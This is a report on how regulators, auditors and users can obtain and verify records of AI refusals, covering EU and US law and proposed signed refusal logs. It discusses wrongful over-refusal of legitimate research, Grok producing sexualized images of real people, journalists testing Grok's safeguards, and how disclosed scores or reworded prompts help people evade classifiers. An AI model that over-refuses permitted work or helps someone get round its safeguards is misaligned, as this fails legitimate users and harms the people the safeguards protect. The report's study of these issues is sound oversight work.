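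Regulators had received 49 applications by May 19, 2026, according to the European Commission (2026). Most concerned social media, but some dealt with AI features. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported the next day that no researcher had yet obtained any data. There has apparently been some progress since, as Vermeulen and Lemoine wrote in September that the nonprofit AlgorithmWatch was using vetted access to study whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

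Article 40(12) offers a quicker route, but only to data that anyone can already see on a service. Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that researchers apply directly to the company for this data. Nonprofit groups can apply without a university affiliation. The route works well for public posts on a social network but reveals little about refusals, which happen in private conversations. It also does not clearly protect researchers from having their accounts suspended for sending test prompts.

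### What the AI Act adds

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. Under Article 12, "high-risk" systems must be able to record events automatically. These include systems used to screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness and prioritize emergency patients. Providers and the organizations using the systems must keep any logs they control for at least six months, and authorities can ask to see them.

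The Act originally set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most of these duties. In November 2025, the Commission proposed delaying them to as late as December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay would matter little to the biologist, because a general chatbot or a laboratory assistant is not normally high-risk. Even for high-risk systems, the Act doesn't name refusals among the events to record. A hospital's triage system might have to log that it gave no recommendation, but the log might not show which component or rule was responsible.

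Other parts of the Act cover general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the providers of these models, evaluate the models itself or through independent experts, restrict the models' sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Unlike the DSA designation, these powers extend to Anthropic and to models that businesses use through an API.

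The Commission could use them to ask for refusal records, but probably for a different purpose from the biologist's. Providers of the most powerful models must test them and reduce risks such as help with biological weapons. Officials checking that duty would mainly want to know which dangerous requests the models answered. They would care less about harmless requests that were refused, because the duty concerns danger, not helpfulness. The Act also gives outside researchers no equivalent of the DSA's vetted access. Burges Salmon observes that the two laws' duties do not match neatly.

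### Data-protection rights

Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people in the EU obtain a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, whatever the size of the service. For the biologist, that should include her stored prompts, and probably any warnings or flags linked to her account. If the company recorded that a classifier blocked her, she has a good argument for seeing that entry too. But the company doesn't have to work out a cause it never recorded, and it can withhold some details to protect other people's rights or its trade secrets.

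Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or "similarly significant" effects on a person. People subject to such decisions can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". A refusal to answer one question about a genome would rarely qualify. A decision to close an account that a scientist needs for work might qualify, particularly if no person reviewed it.

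In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on how much a company must explain about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that she was entitled to an understandable account of how the system had used her data, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It could be acceptable to tell her how much the result would have changed with different data, which resembles the counterfactual tests that researchers run on refusals.

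The court also ruled that a company that wants to keep part of the explanation secret as a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests. This gives the individual more protection than Article 42(5) of the DSA gives the public, but only for decisions serious enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR.

### The United States

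US regulators can obtain refusal records during an investigation. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer-protection violations. The agency reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, Axios reported that the FTC had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

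The FTC enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. It could reasonably ask for refusal logs if it suspected that a company was giving customers false reasons or secretly weakening a product they had paid for. Anthropic's original plan for Fable 5 raises that kind of question, though the company had disclosed the hidden safeguard in its system card. The FTC generally keeps investigation documents confidential, so researchers and users would learn about the logs only if the agency brought a case or published its findings.

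US law requires a lender that turns down a credit application to tell the applicant the main reasons, even if a complex algorithm made the decision. This duty does not extend to answers from a chatbot.

California has gone further than most states on AI transparency, but its main laws don't require companies to report how many requests they refused or why. SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents to the state. SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report each year, starting in July 2027, how often they referred users to crisis services. That is closer to a refusal total because it counts one kind of safety intervention.

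Courts might strike down a stronger law. California once required large social media companies to report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech and extremism. X sued, and in September 2024 a federal appeals court found that those requirements probably violated the First Amendment by forcing the company to speak about controversial subjects. California later agreed not to enforce them. A law requiring AI companies to publish refusals by political topic could face the same objection. A law requiring them to report only neutral facts, such as whether a refusal came from a classifier or the model, might be easier to defend.

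### Who can demand what

The table covers the main powers in each legal system. The DSA entries for ChatGPT that depend on its designation apply from January 2027.

| Who | What they can demand | From whom | Are refusal causes covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected user | Statement of reasons under DSA Article 17 | Hosting services | Probably for account suspensions; probably not for single refusals |
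| Affected user | Personal data, and an explanation of significant automated decisions, under the GDPR | Any company handling the user's data | Only if the company recorded the cause or the decision had serious effects |
| Public | Moderation reports and edited risk and audit reports under DSA Article 42 | Very large services, including ChatGPT | Not specifically |
| Independent auditor | Relevant data, premises and answers under DSA Article 37 | Very large services, including ChatGPT | Yes, where relevant to a DSA duty |
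| European Commission and Coimisiún na Meán | Data and explanations under DSA Article 40 | Very large services established in Ireland, including ChatGPT | Yes, if needed to check compliance |
| Vetted researcher | Non-public data on systemic risks under DSA Article 40(4) | Very large services, including ChatGPT | Probably, if the records exist |
| Other qualifying researchers | Publicly accessible data under DSA Article 40(12) | Very large services, including ChatGPT | Almost never, because refusals are private |
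| National authorities | Logs under the AI Act, once those duties apply | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Not specifically |
| European Commission | Documents and access to models under the AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models | Possibly, mainly to check for dangerous answers |
| FTC | Documents and testimony in an investigation | Companies it suspects of unfair or deceptive practices | Yes, if relevant to the investigation |
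| State of California | Safety frameworks, incident reports and counts of crisis referrals | Large AI developers and companion chatbot operators | No |

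## How a refusal log could be built and checked

Researchers can reliably audit refusals only if the company records their causes in a log it can't secretly edit. *Verifiable AI Refusal Events using SCITT* (Kamimura, 2026) proposes the most detailed public design for a refusal log that outsiders could check.

The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. The draft is not a standard and has no formal standing at the IETF. Its sole author is Kamimura, of the VeritasChain Standards Organization in Japan, and it expires in April 2027 unless Kamimura renews it. VeritasChain has published trial software, but Kamimura knows of no implementation by anyone else. No regulator, court or auditor has accepted evidence in this format.

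### The Grok images

Kamimura argues for such a log mainly by pointing to an incident on the social network X. In late December 2025, users began asking X's built-in chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real women and children to show them in bikinis or sexual poses. Grok's account posted the results publicly. In *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) counted 4.4 million images in nine days, up from about 312,000 in the previous nine. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualized images of women.

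The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a research group, estimated that there were about 3 million sexualized images, including about 23,000 of children. It extrapolated the figure for children from 101 images in a random sample of 20,000, so the true number could easily be a few thousand higher or lower.

These figures cover only images that Grok's account posted. Outsiders had no way to count the requests that Grok refused, so they couldn't tell whether X's safeguards were stopping most such requests or almost none.

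Kamimura writes that the provider claimed its moderation was working at the time, but the public statements were more mixed. *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quoted an early January post from Grok's account that acknowledged "lapses in safeguards". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) reported that X announced new restrictions in mid-January to stop Grok from undressing real people. X also wrote that it still had "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity. According to Conger and colleagues, the restrictions did not extend to Grok's own app and website.

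Nine Reuters journalists tried to test the new safeguards from outside by asking Grok to edit clothed photos of themselves and each other to show them in sexualized or humiliating poses, according to The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent*. Grok produced the images for 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43 at the end of the month. The journalists couldn't tell whether X had changed the model or its rules in between. Even if nothing had changed, a difference that large between the two rates would arise by chance about one time in ten.

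They also couldn't always tell why the other 24 requests had failed. Only seven replies called the request inappropriate. At other times Grok didn't respond, returned a generic error or produced a picture of someone else.

Regulators have more power than journalists but still depend on the company's records. The British regulator Ofcom opened its case on January 12 (*Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company*, 2026). The case was still open in mid-October, when Ofcom narrowed it to illegal content and to complaints and reporting, according to Digital Policy Alert. X must answer Ofcom's requests for information accurately and completely or face fines, but it can hand over only what it kept. The European Commission's separate investigation was also unresolved in December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three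 annual risk reports had assessed Grok.

### From request to receipt

Kamimura's design records every request, including those that the system answers. If Anthropic used it for Claude Fable 5, the biologist's question about her virus genome would go through five steps:

1. Before any safety check, Anthropic's software writes an "attempt" entry with an ID, the time, the name of the AI system, the type of input and a hash of the prompt.
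2. When the request ends, the software writes one outcome that cites the attempt's ID: "deny" for a refusal, "generate" for an answer or "error" for a technical failure.
3. The software signs both entries.
4. It sends them to an outside organization, called a transparency service, which adds them to a permanent log.
5. The service returns a receipt for each entry, and Anthropic stores the receipts.

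A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text. The same text always produces the same code, but changing one letter produces a completely different one. Nobody can work backwards from the code to the text, so the log can identify a prompt without containing it.

A digital signature shows who wrote an entry. Anthropic would sign the entry with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm that the signature belongs to that exact text. If someone later changed "deny" to "generate", the signature would no longer match.

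Anthropic could still rewrite the entry and sign the new version. *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), a separate draft about AI agents, warns that whoever runs an ordinary log can silently alter or omit entries. The receipt guards against rewriting because, with a transparency service, another organization also holds the original.

Kamimura takes this part of the design from an approved IETF standard for tracking the origins of software, published in June 2026. In *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues compare registration to having a document notarized. A notary can confirm that someone signed a statement on a certain day without knowing whether the statement is true.

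In a common version of such a log, the service hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes those results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. Changing any old entry would change that final hash. To prove that a log of a million entries contains the biologist's refusal, the service needs to supply only about 20 hashes, which the auditor can combine with the hash of the refusal to recalculate the final hash.

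The service could also cheat by showing different versions of the log to different people. Auditors can catch this by comparing the final hashes they receive, and a company can register its entries with several services. Kamimura acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against a company colluding with a service.

### Checking for missing entries

Every attempt must have exactly one outcome, which gives auditors a simple check. Suppose a service registers 1,000 attempts in an hour, and its log shows 962 answers, 31 refusals and 5 errors:

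962 + 31 + 5 = 998

Two attempts have no outcome. They may still be in progress, perhaps awaiting human review. Otherwise, the logging software may have crashed or someone may have withheld the outcomes. The auditor can look up the two IDs and ask the company to explain.

The auditor has to match the IDs as well as compare the totals, because the totals would still balance if one attempt were wrongly recorded with two outcomes and another with none.

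The order of the steps matters because a company that logged requests only after the safety check could leave out the embarrassing ones. In the August 2026 version of the draft, Kamimura wrote that recording the attempt first "prevents" such selective logging. In the October version, Kamimura claims only that recording first makes selective logging "detectable" among the attempts the company registered.

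The weaker claim is correct because the check can't detect a request that the company never logged. If the service received 1,050 requests but logged only 1,000, the auditor would see the same 1,000 attempts and the same two gaps. The check would also miss an answered request that the company deleted along with its outcome. The log would then show 999 attempts, 961 answers, 31 refusals and 5 errors, which still leaves two gaps.

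If the company deleted a pair after registering it, the transparency service's copy would expose the deletion. But Kamimura suggests daily registration for companies that keep a log voluntarily, which would give them up to a day to remove pairs before registering them. For stricter uses, the draft recommends registering entries within minutes or seconds.

Researchers could look for unlogged requests by sending some of their own, noting the times and asking for the matching log entries. If a company left out 5% of requests at random, 60 test requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing from the log. If it left out only 0.1%, researchers would need about 3,000 for the same chance. If it left out only requests for sexualized photos of real people, harmless test requests would not reveal the omission, however many researchers sent.

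Auditors could also compare the log with a count the company keeps for another purpose, such as billing developers. This would miss some refusals, since Anthropic doesn't charge for certain blocked requests. Kamimura mentions trusted hardware, which can prove what software a computer is running, but notes that this doesn't prove the software logged every request.

A company might also log requests that no customer sent, and the hashes, signatures and receipts for them would all be valid. After an incident like Grok's, it could send itself thousands of obviously illegal prompts, refuse them all and report a high refusal rate.

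The three outcomes can also hide real refusals. If Fable 5 blocks the biologist's question and Opus 5 answers it, the natural entry is "generate", because she received an answer. The same entry could cover a deliberately weakened answer, or a refusal written by the main model, since the model generated text. A company could also enter a refusal as an "error". Grok's failures in the Reuters tests would be hard to classify for the same reason, and a picture of the wrong person would probably count as "generate".

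Even a complete and accurate log doesn't show that the system was right to refuse. Kamimura writes that a record establishes only "that a refusal was claimed and when".

### What the biologist's entry should contain

Under Kamimura's draft, the log entry for the biologist's refused request needs only its type, an ID, the time, the name of the AI system and the ID of her attempt. The category, score and reason are optional, and no field identifies the component that refused. The reason in Kamimura's sample entry is "Content policy violation detected", which is about as informative as the template sentences platforms send to the DSA database. The draft suggests ten categories of harm, plus "other". None of the ten specifically covers biology, so the refusal would probably go under "other".

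These choices suit the problem Kamimura set out to solve. After the Grok incident, people wanted to know whether the company had refused such requests at all, but the biologist already knows that her request failed and wants to know why.

The format lets companies add their own fields, so it could hold the missing information. The example below is invented and assumes that the laboratory software company has not set up a fallback.

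| Field | Entry for the biologist's request | In Kamimura's draft? |
|---|---|---|
| ID and time | Request 4471, October 5, 2026, 14:02 | Required |
| Model requested | Claude Fable 5 | Optional |
| Deciding component and its version | Input biology classifier, August 2026 version | No |
| Score and threshold | 0.81, with a threshold of 0.70 | Score only, and optional |
| Rule, its owner and its version | Anthropic's restriction on virology, August 2026 version | Only an optional code for the overall policy |
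| Action taken | Blocked before the model replied; no fallback | Only "deny" |
| Would another component have refused? | The main model declined in 2 of 10 private reruns | No |
| Appeal result | Rejected on October 12; reviewer suggested the verification programme | Only an optional mark that a person was involved |

The draft puts the policy code in the record of the attempt, which the software writes before any safety check. The code can therefore identify the set of rules in force but not the particular rule that led to the refusal. The record of the outcome should include that rule and the component that applied it.

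The row about another component would be marked "not tested" in most entries, but it is still useful. In this example, it shows that the classifier was the main obstacle, since the model would usually have helped.

Appeal results are hard to record because nobody can edit a permanent log, and an attempt with two outcomes fails the completeness check. If a reviewer reversed a refusal and the company added a "generate" entry for the same attempt, an auditor would see an error. The format needs another type of entry, perhaps called "review", that cites the original refusal. Companies could add the results of reruns in the same way.

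A company would also have to decide which of these fields to show the biologist, since a score and threshold could be more useful to an attacker than to her. At a minimum, her refusal notice could include the request ID so that she can complain without describing the whole exchange.

El Touny, whose requests Copilot refused, makes six recommendations for better refusals, but a log is not among them. She wants companies to obtain parents' consent for minors, adapt the wording of refusals to vulnerable people, offer optional identity checks for research on sensitive material, and let users help shape refusals by choosing between two replies. She also wants systems to give a milder or partial answer where possible. When a refusal is unavoidable, they should explain it briefly and, if possible, offer an alternative.

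That explanation would be more reliable if the company took it from a log. Copilot gave El Touny a fuller reason only after she asked again, and she couldn't check it against any record. Some of her other proposals would complicate the log. A partial answer would need its own outcome code, and identity checks could add documents or face scans to the data a company has to protect.

### Test records for AI agents

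Kamimura's draft covers requests for content and refers to a companion draft for the actions of AI agents. *Refusal Transparency* (Sabey, 2026) proposes signed records of staged attacks on the software that controls what an agent may do. It is also one author's draft with no formal standing.

Suppose the biologist's laboratory lets an agent prepare DNA orders but requires a person to approve each one. In a test, the agent would try to place an order without approval. The record would contain a description of the attack, the exact error message returned when it was blocked, and a signed list of every event in the test. If the list included the prepared order but no "order placed" event, a reader could confirm that, according to the system's own records, the attack had failed. If the order went through, the record would label the result an "unexpected pass".

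Sabey requires the exact error message that an ordinary user would receive, rather than a summary written later. Kamimura's draft lacks this useful feature.

A dishonest company could pass the test once and publish the same result every month. To prevent this, each run has a seed, a long number from which the software calculates the test's IDs. A new seed produces new IDs, so an old list of events won't match. Companies can also calculate each seed from the previous record, which links the tests in order and would reveal a missing one.

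The company still tests its own system. Sabey acknowledges that the record doesn't prove which version of the software it tested, so a company could attack a stricter copy than the one its customers use. The record also doesn't cover attacks outside the test or behavior between tests. A later version of the format may let an independent tester sign the record too.

Staged attacks involve no customers' data, so these records are much easier to publish than a log of real requests. But they show only whether the software blocks actions it should block. To find wrongful refusals, the tests would also need to include permitted actions, such as an order a person had approved.

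### What a log could reveal about users

Prompts can reveal illnesses, religious doubts and unfinished inventions. The log in Kamimura's design covers everyone who uses the service, not only those it refuses. In the example with 1,000 attempts, more than 96% of the entries are about requests the system answered.

Kamimura forbids storing the prompt in the log and requires only its hash. This protects a long, unusual prompt, such as one containing an unpublished genome, but not a short question that someone could guess. Everyone who types "Am I pregnant?" produces the same hash, so an employer with a copy of the log could hash those words and search for the result. An ordinary graphics card can test billions of guesses a second. If the entry also included the optional code for the user's account, the employer might learn who had asked.

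The same weakness could occasionally help someone. A woman who feared that a stranger had asked Grok to undress her in a photo could have a regulator hash the photo and search the log for that hash. This would work only with an identical copy of the file, because cropping or compressing it changes the hash.

To deter people from guessing prompts from their hashes, Kamimura proposes restricting access to the log, limiting the number of searches and deleting entries after a time. These measures don't help once someone has copied the log. A company could instead add a secret random number to each prompt before hashing it, so that nobody could test a guess without that number. The company could give an auditor the numbers for selected entries and later destroy the numbers.

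The remaining fields can also reveal private information. Times show when a person is awake or working, and a session code links one request to the next. If a small biotechnology firm had 200 virology refusals in one night, a competitor could guess what it was working on. Birkholz and colleagues allow companies to encrypt entries before registering them, so the transparency service doesn't need to be able to read them.

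Permanent logs also conflict with people's right to have their data deleted, which EU law gives them in many situations. Kamimura recommends "crypto-shredding", in which a company encrypts data and later destroys the key. The encrypted entry stays in the log, but nobody can read it.

OpenAI's customers with zero data retention are the hardest to include in a refusal log. They might accept an entry that recorded only the component, rule and action, but even a hash of the prompt could break the promise not to retain data if someone could guess the prompt and check it against the hash. OpenAI could send the signed entry to the customer, keep only a count for itself, and let the customer decide whether to show the entry to an auditor. Auditors would then see only the entries that customers chose to share, and a customer with something to hide would probably not share any.

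### Keeping enough to check

An auditor has to read the prompt, not just its hash, to tell whether a refusal was a mistake, so a company that wants independent checks must keep at least some prompts outside the log. The auditor can then hash the prompt the company provides and compare the result with the log entry. If they match, the company has not substituted a more dangerous prompt to justify the refusal.

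Keeping only a random sample of prompts exposes the fewest people. If reviewers needed only 400 prompts, a service with five million refusals could delete the other 4,999,600. The auditor should choose the sample after the company registers the entries, because otherwise the company could prepare flattering entries for the sample.

Such a sample would mostly miss small groups. If one refusal in 1,000 were in Estonian, a sample of 400 would contain none about two times in three, so researchers studying Estonian refusals would need a separate sample. The biologist's prompt would probably not be kept either, which would make her appeal harder unless she had saved a copy.

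Deleting prompts quickly protects everyone but leaves little time to investigate. Anthropic's 30-day retention period is long enough for its staff to handle a complaint made soon after a refusal. A university team using the DSA's procedure could wait almost eight months for access, and by then the company would have deleted every prompt from the month that led the team to apply. Kamimura suggests keeping log entries for at least six months, or for two to five years in uses with stricter requirements, but those entries don't contain prompts. A regulator could solve part of the problem by ordering the company to preserve a sample of prompts as soon as a team applies.

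A secure research room, like the processing environment that regulators can require under the DSA, is the only one of these remedies that lets outsiders judge individual refusals in detail. It is also slow and expensive, because staff have to vet the researchers, supervise access and check every table before it leaves the room. Strangers can still read the users' prompts, though far fewer than if the company published the data.

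Published totals can also identify people. If a table showed one virology refusal in Malta in March, colleagues might guess whose it was. Adding a random number to each total makes such guesses unreliable. In differential privacy, a formal version of this method, a company sets a limit on how much one person's data can affect the published figures.

Suppose the noise changes each count by no more than 30 in 95% of cases. A total of 5,895 refusals would typically change by less than 1%, but a true count of 12 refusals in Estonian could appear as anything from 0 to 42. The noise therefore hides small disparities as well as individuals. Hiding a person who sent hundreds of refused requests would take much more noise, unless the table counted accounts instead of requests.

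A company could combine these methods by keeping coded entries for two years, deleting most prompts after 30 days, holding a random sample in a research room for a year, and publishing totals with noise added. Storage would be a modest expense. If each request added three kilobytes of entries and receipts, a service with a billion requests a day would produce three terabytes daily, or about two petabytes over two years. The company could also register one hash and an entry count for each batch, rather than registering every entry separately.

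Reviewers' time would cost more. If a specialist needed ten minutes to judge each prompt, a sample of 400 would take 67 hours. Monthly samples for eight areas of the rules would need about three full-time reviewers, and those reviewing the biology sample would have to understand virology. A company the size of Anthropic or OpenAI can afford this. A small firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model could struggle to. However, the model's provider is better placed to keep the log, except for refusals that come from the firm's own filters.

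## Whether disclosing reasons helps people evade safeguards

When an AI company explains its refusals to honest users, it also explains them to people seeking prohibited help. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it hid one of Fable 5's safeguards, and the EU may have had the same worry when it exempted spam from its rules on explanations. The argument has four premises:

1. A reason contains information about where a safeguard's limits lie.
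2. People seeking prohibited help would use that information.
3. They could not learn as much without it.
4. The added harm exceeds the benefit to everyone else.

If all four conditions hold, the company should keep the reason to itself. But they can hold for some fields in a refusal log and not others. An exact classifier score might meet all four, while the name of a published rule might meet none.

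### How much a reason gives away

In information theory, one bit is what a person learns from a yes-or-no answer when both answers were equally likely. Anthropic's classifier refusals have six possible labels, counting the five named categories and the blank for refusals that fit none of them. If all six were equally likely, learning the label would add log2(6), or about 2.6 bits.

The table gives the maximum for several fields. The list of 200 clauses and the formats of the scores are invented.

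| Field | Possible values | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the service refused | 2 | 1 bit |
| Deciding component: account limit, classifier or model | 3 | 1.6 bits |
| Policy area | 6 | 2.6 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1, to two decimal places | 101 | 6.7 bits |
| Exact clause of the rules | 200 | 7.6 bits |
| Score from 0 to 1, to four decimal places | 10,001 | 13.3 bits |

A label usually adds less information than the maximum, because some labels are more common than others. The average is the sum of p × log2(1/p) over all the labels, where p is the probability of each. If 90% of refusals had one label and the other five had 2% each, the average would be only 0.7 bits. What a person already knows reduces the average further. The biologist who submitted a virus genome would expect the label `bio`. If she were 99% sure, with the other five labels equally likely, seeing the label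 would add about 0.1 bits on average.

Hiding the label for only one area doesn't work well, because if a company left it blank only for biology refusals, anyone could identify those refusals by the blank. The company would have to leave the label blank for several areas.

The number of bits disclosed is an imperfect guide to the harm a disclosure could do. A random request ID can contain 128 bits and be useless to an attacker, while the answer to "Is the filter switched off tonight?" contains at most one bit and could be disastrous. The exact clause can contain more bits than a two-decimal score, but the company may already have published it. A score shows how the safeguard responded to one request. Attackers can exploit repeated answers from a filter, and exact scores would make each answer more useful to them.

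The measure also doesn't account for who receives the information. A would-be attacker may learn nothing new from the policy area, but the biologist could learn from it that she should apply for verification instead of rewriting her question.

### Do explanations lead to more violations?

Social networks provide the most evidence, though it concerns posts rather than requests to an AI. Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert studied 32 million Reddit posts in 2019. According to their abstract, reproduced in the forum discussion *Transparency in moderation really matters*, explaining a removal reduced the odds that moderators would remove the user's later posts. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from people. The review *A framework for promoting online prosocial behavior via digital interventions* reports that detailed explanations had a stronger effect than short ones.

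*Removing social media posts may improve future content, study finds* (Alsup, 2026) describes a newer study of about 10,000 Reddit users in 40 communities that points the same way. Users broke fewer rules after moderators removed one of their posts, and the effect was stronger when users received a reason or guidelines.

Removal alone can also change behavior. *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines* (2022) found that Facebook users broke fewer rules after the platform's software deleted one of their comments. Researchers therefore have to compare explained removals with unexplained ones to isolate the effect of an explanation. Even that comparison can mislead if moderators explain removals more often to users who seem willing to listen.

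Zhou, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Who, Why, and How*, analysed 11.8 million moderation events on Reddit for "resistance", defined as an unusually high rate of later removals. Messages that explained causes were associated with less resistance, but longer and more elaborate messages were associated with more. The association with length was much stronger for harmful or illegal content (an estimate of 0.90) than for account problems (0.19). Most users had no later removals, so these differences concern a minority. The study is observational, so the messages may not have caused the resistance. Still, it gives companies some reason to keep refusal notices short when the subject is dangerous.

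None of this research can easily detect successful evasion. Zhou and colleagues count people as compliant if they keep posting and moderators rarely remove their later posts, so a user who learned to break the rules without getting caught would also count. *Content Removal as a Moderation Strategy* (2019) examined rule-breaking after comment removals in a Reddit debating community. The review of digital interventions reports that users there became more likely to avoid wording that broke the rules, but their comments did not become less toxic. A forum might accept that as progress, but it would be a failure for an AI company if users learned to put dangerous requests in more careful words.

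Explanations could also teach people who only read them. *Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2023) compared Reddit users who had commented in a discussion containing a removal explanation with similar users who had not. The bystanders later posted more, but the quality of their posts did not significantly improve.

These studies support giving ordinary users reasons, since most seem to break the rules less often afterwards, or at least no more often. They are weak evidence about the few people determined to evade safeguards. If an explanation helped 999 users follow the rules and one evade them, the average result would look excellent, but that one user could matter most if the request were about biological weapons.

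### When people learn the decision rule

Research on welfare and credit provides better evidence about people with a strong incentive to adapt. *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) reports an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya. An app recorded how participants used their phones and offered them rewards for behaving like a certain type of person. Some could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as high-income.

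When the researchers disclosed the decision rule, the predictive performance of standard algorithms fell by 23% on average. They then built algorithms that accounted for how easily people could fake each habit. For example, participants found it easier to change the messages they sent than those they received. With this design, disclosure reduced performance by about 8%.

Colombia had a similar problem nationally with the poverty score it used to decide who qualified for benefits such as health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) found that after local officials learned the formula, a sharp break appeared in the distribution of scores exactly at the eligibility threshold. The break was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive. Björkegren and colleagues cite an estimate that the manipulation was equivalent to 7% of the national health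 and social security budget.

Both cases support the worry about disclosing scores and thresholds. They are less relevant to disclosing a policy label, because the people involved learned how the system calculated its decisions, not just the general reason for one decision. The Colombian case also shows a risk in disclosing only to officials, since the officials who received the formula had their own reasons to misuse it.

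Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that disclosure seriously increases the risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

- The test is loose enough for someone to pass without meeting the real standard.
- The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
- Changing it costs less than the likely reward.
- The change makes people look more eligible without making them more eligible.

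An AI classifier can meet these conditions more easily than a credit score. Borrowers can't change their age, and improving their finances takes time, but anyone can reword a prompt in seconds. Zhang and colleagues found that replacing one influential word with a synonym could change how often models refused. Companies therefore have a better case for hiding the details of a classifier than many lenders have for hiding how they score borrowers.

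Some refusals can be explained with little risk. If an account lacks access because the user's organization has not passed verification, telling the user so does not help them bypass it. If an airline's assistant won't discuss the weather, someone getting around that rule would do little harm.

Under the last condition, a person who gets help with a weapon by disguising the request has gamed the system, while the biologist who rewords a harmless question after a mistaken refusal has corrected an error. Cofone and Strandburg count such corrections as a benefit of disclosure. A company may not be able to tell the two kinds of rewording apart, so it has to consider both when it decides what to reveal.

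### What people can learn without a reason

Someone who knowingly asks for prohibited help learns little from a notice naming the prohibition. A user whose request fails already knows what they asked for and often which model answered instead, and the main rules are public. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) sets out prohibitions that apply to everyone and warns that real-time safeguards may block some outputs.

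Researchers have also identified influences on refusals without help from providers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* used only the models' replies to link refusals of legitimate cybersecurity requests to security-related keywords.

But finding that link took more than two thousand requests, and a stated reason might have saved some of that effort. Secrecy can therefore still slow people down and discourage those with little patience. It is least effective against well-funded groups, which are often the ones companies fear most.

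Secrecy can even increase a system's errors. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) points out that people try to learn a hidden classifier and game it anyway. It defines the "price of opacity" as the hidden classifier's error minus that of a transparent one, when both are designed to resist gaming, and gives a condition under which the hidden classifier makes more errors.

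*Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) has a related result for classifiers that change over time. In its model, people who can't see the current classifier adapt to a weighted average of earlier ones. Hiding the classifier can multiply the bound on the decision-maker's mistakes by 1/(1 − γ), where γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets the weighting. At γ = 0.8, the bound is five times as high. One intuition is that a company can prepare for people's responses more easily when they know the rule than when they have to guess it.

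These results come from mathematical models, not tests of AI safeguards. The models count mistakes equally, but one answer that helps someone build a weapon could do more harm than thousands of wrongful refusals. The results show that secrecy doesn't always make a classifier more accurate, but they don't show that Anthropic or OpenAI should publish their classifiers.

### Charging for refused requests

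Anthropic discloses the policy area of most classifier refusals. Its API charges for requests refused before any output if the refusal is labelled `bio`, `frontier_llm` or `reasoning_extraction`, in order "to disrupt attempts to circumvent Anthropic's safeguards at scale". Refusals labelled `cyber` or `general_harms`, or with no label, are free unless the model has already produced some output.

Charging for each refused request would affect heavy users most. At one cent per refusal, someone with a million refused requests would pay $10,000, while a biologist refused 20 times would pay 20 cents. The charge wouldn't stop a government or a rich criminal group, but it would make mass probing more expensive without removing the label that the biologist needs.

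Anthropic justifies its choice of categories by saying that, as of September 2026, it measures "low volumes of false positives" in them. A low volume can still be a large share of a category's refusals. If a category had 100 refusals a month and 60 were mistakes, the volume would be low, but most of the people affected would have done nothing wrong. The count of false positives also leaves out harmless work that the rules prohibit, such as much of the biologist's virology.

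Charging for refusals also gives a company a small financial interest in refusing, or at least less incentive to fix mistakes. A refusal log could reduce this problem by recording whether the user paid, so the company could refund the charge if a reviewer reversed the decision. The company could also publish the number of wrongful refusals it charged for.

Anthropic charges for `reasoning_extraction` refusals but still explains them in detail. It lists the kinds of instruction that usually cause them, and tells developers where to look for those instructions and what to ask for instead. It evidently considers this advice worth giving, even though some readers may want to copy its models.

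Anthropic is less open about fallbacks, and does not publish which model takes over by default for each model and category. It presents automatic routing as a convenience that saves developers from updating their own lists when its recommendations change. Every response names the model that answered, so developers can work out much of the routing from ordinary use, and keeping the full list private probably adds little security.

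OpenAI instead limits the detail it discloses. The four error types in its alerts about stopped agents add at most two bits of information, and it calls the accompanying reason a "customer-safe description". The phrase suggests that OpenAI considered what it could safely reveal, though it may have been thinking of privacy as well as evasion. Both companies evidently accept the risk of disclosing a broad category, though neither's practice proves that its labels are harmless.

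### Weighing the harm against the benefit

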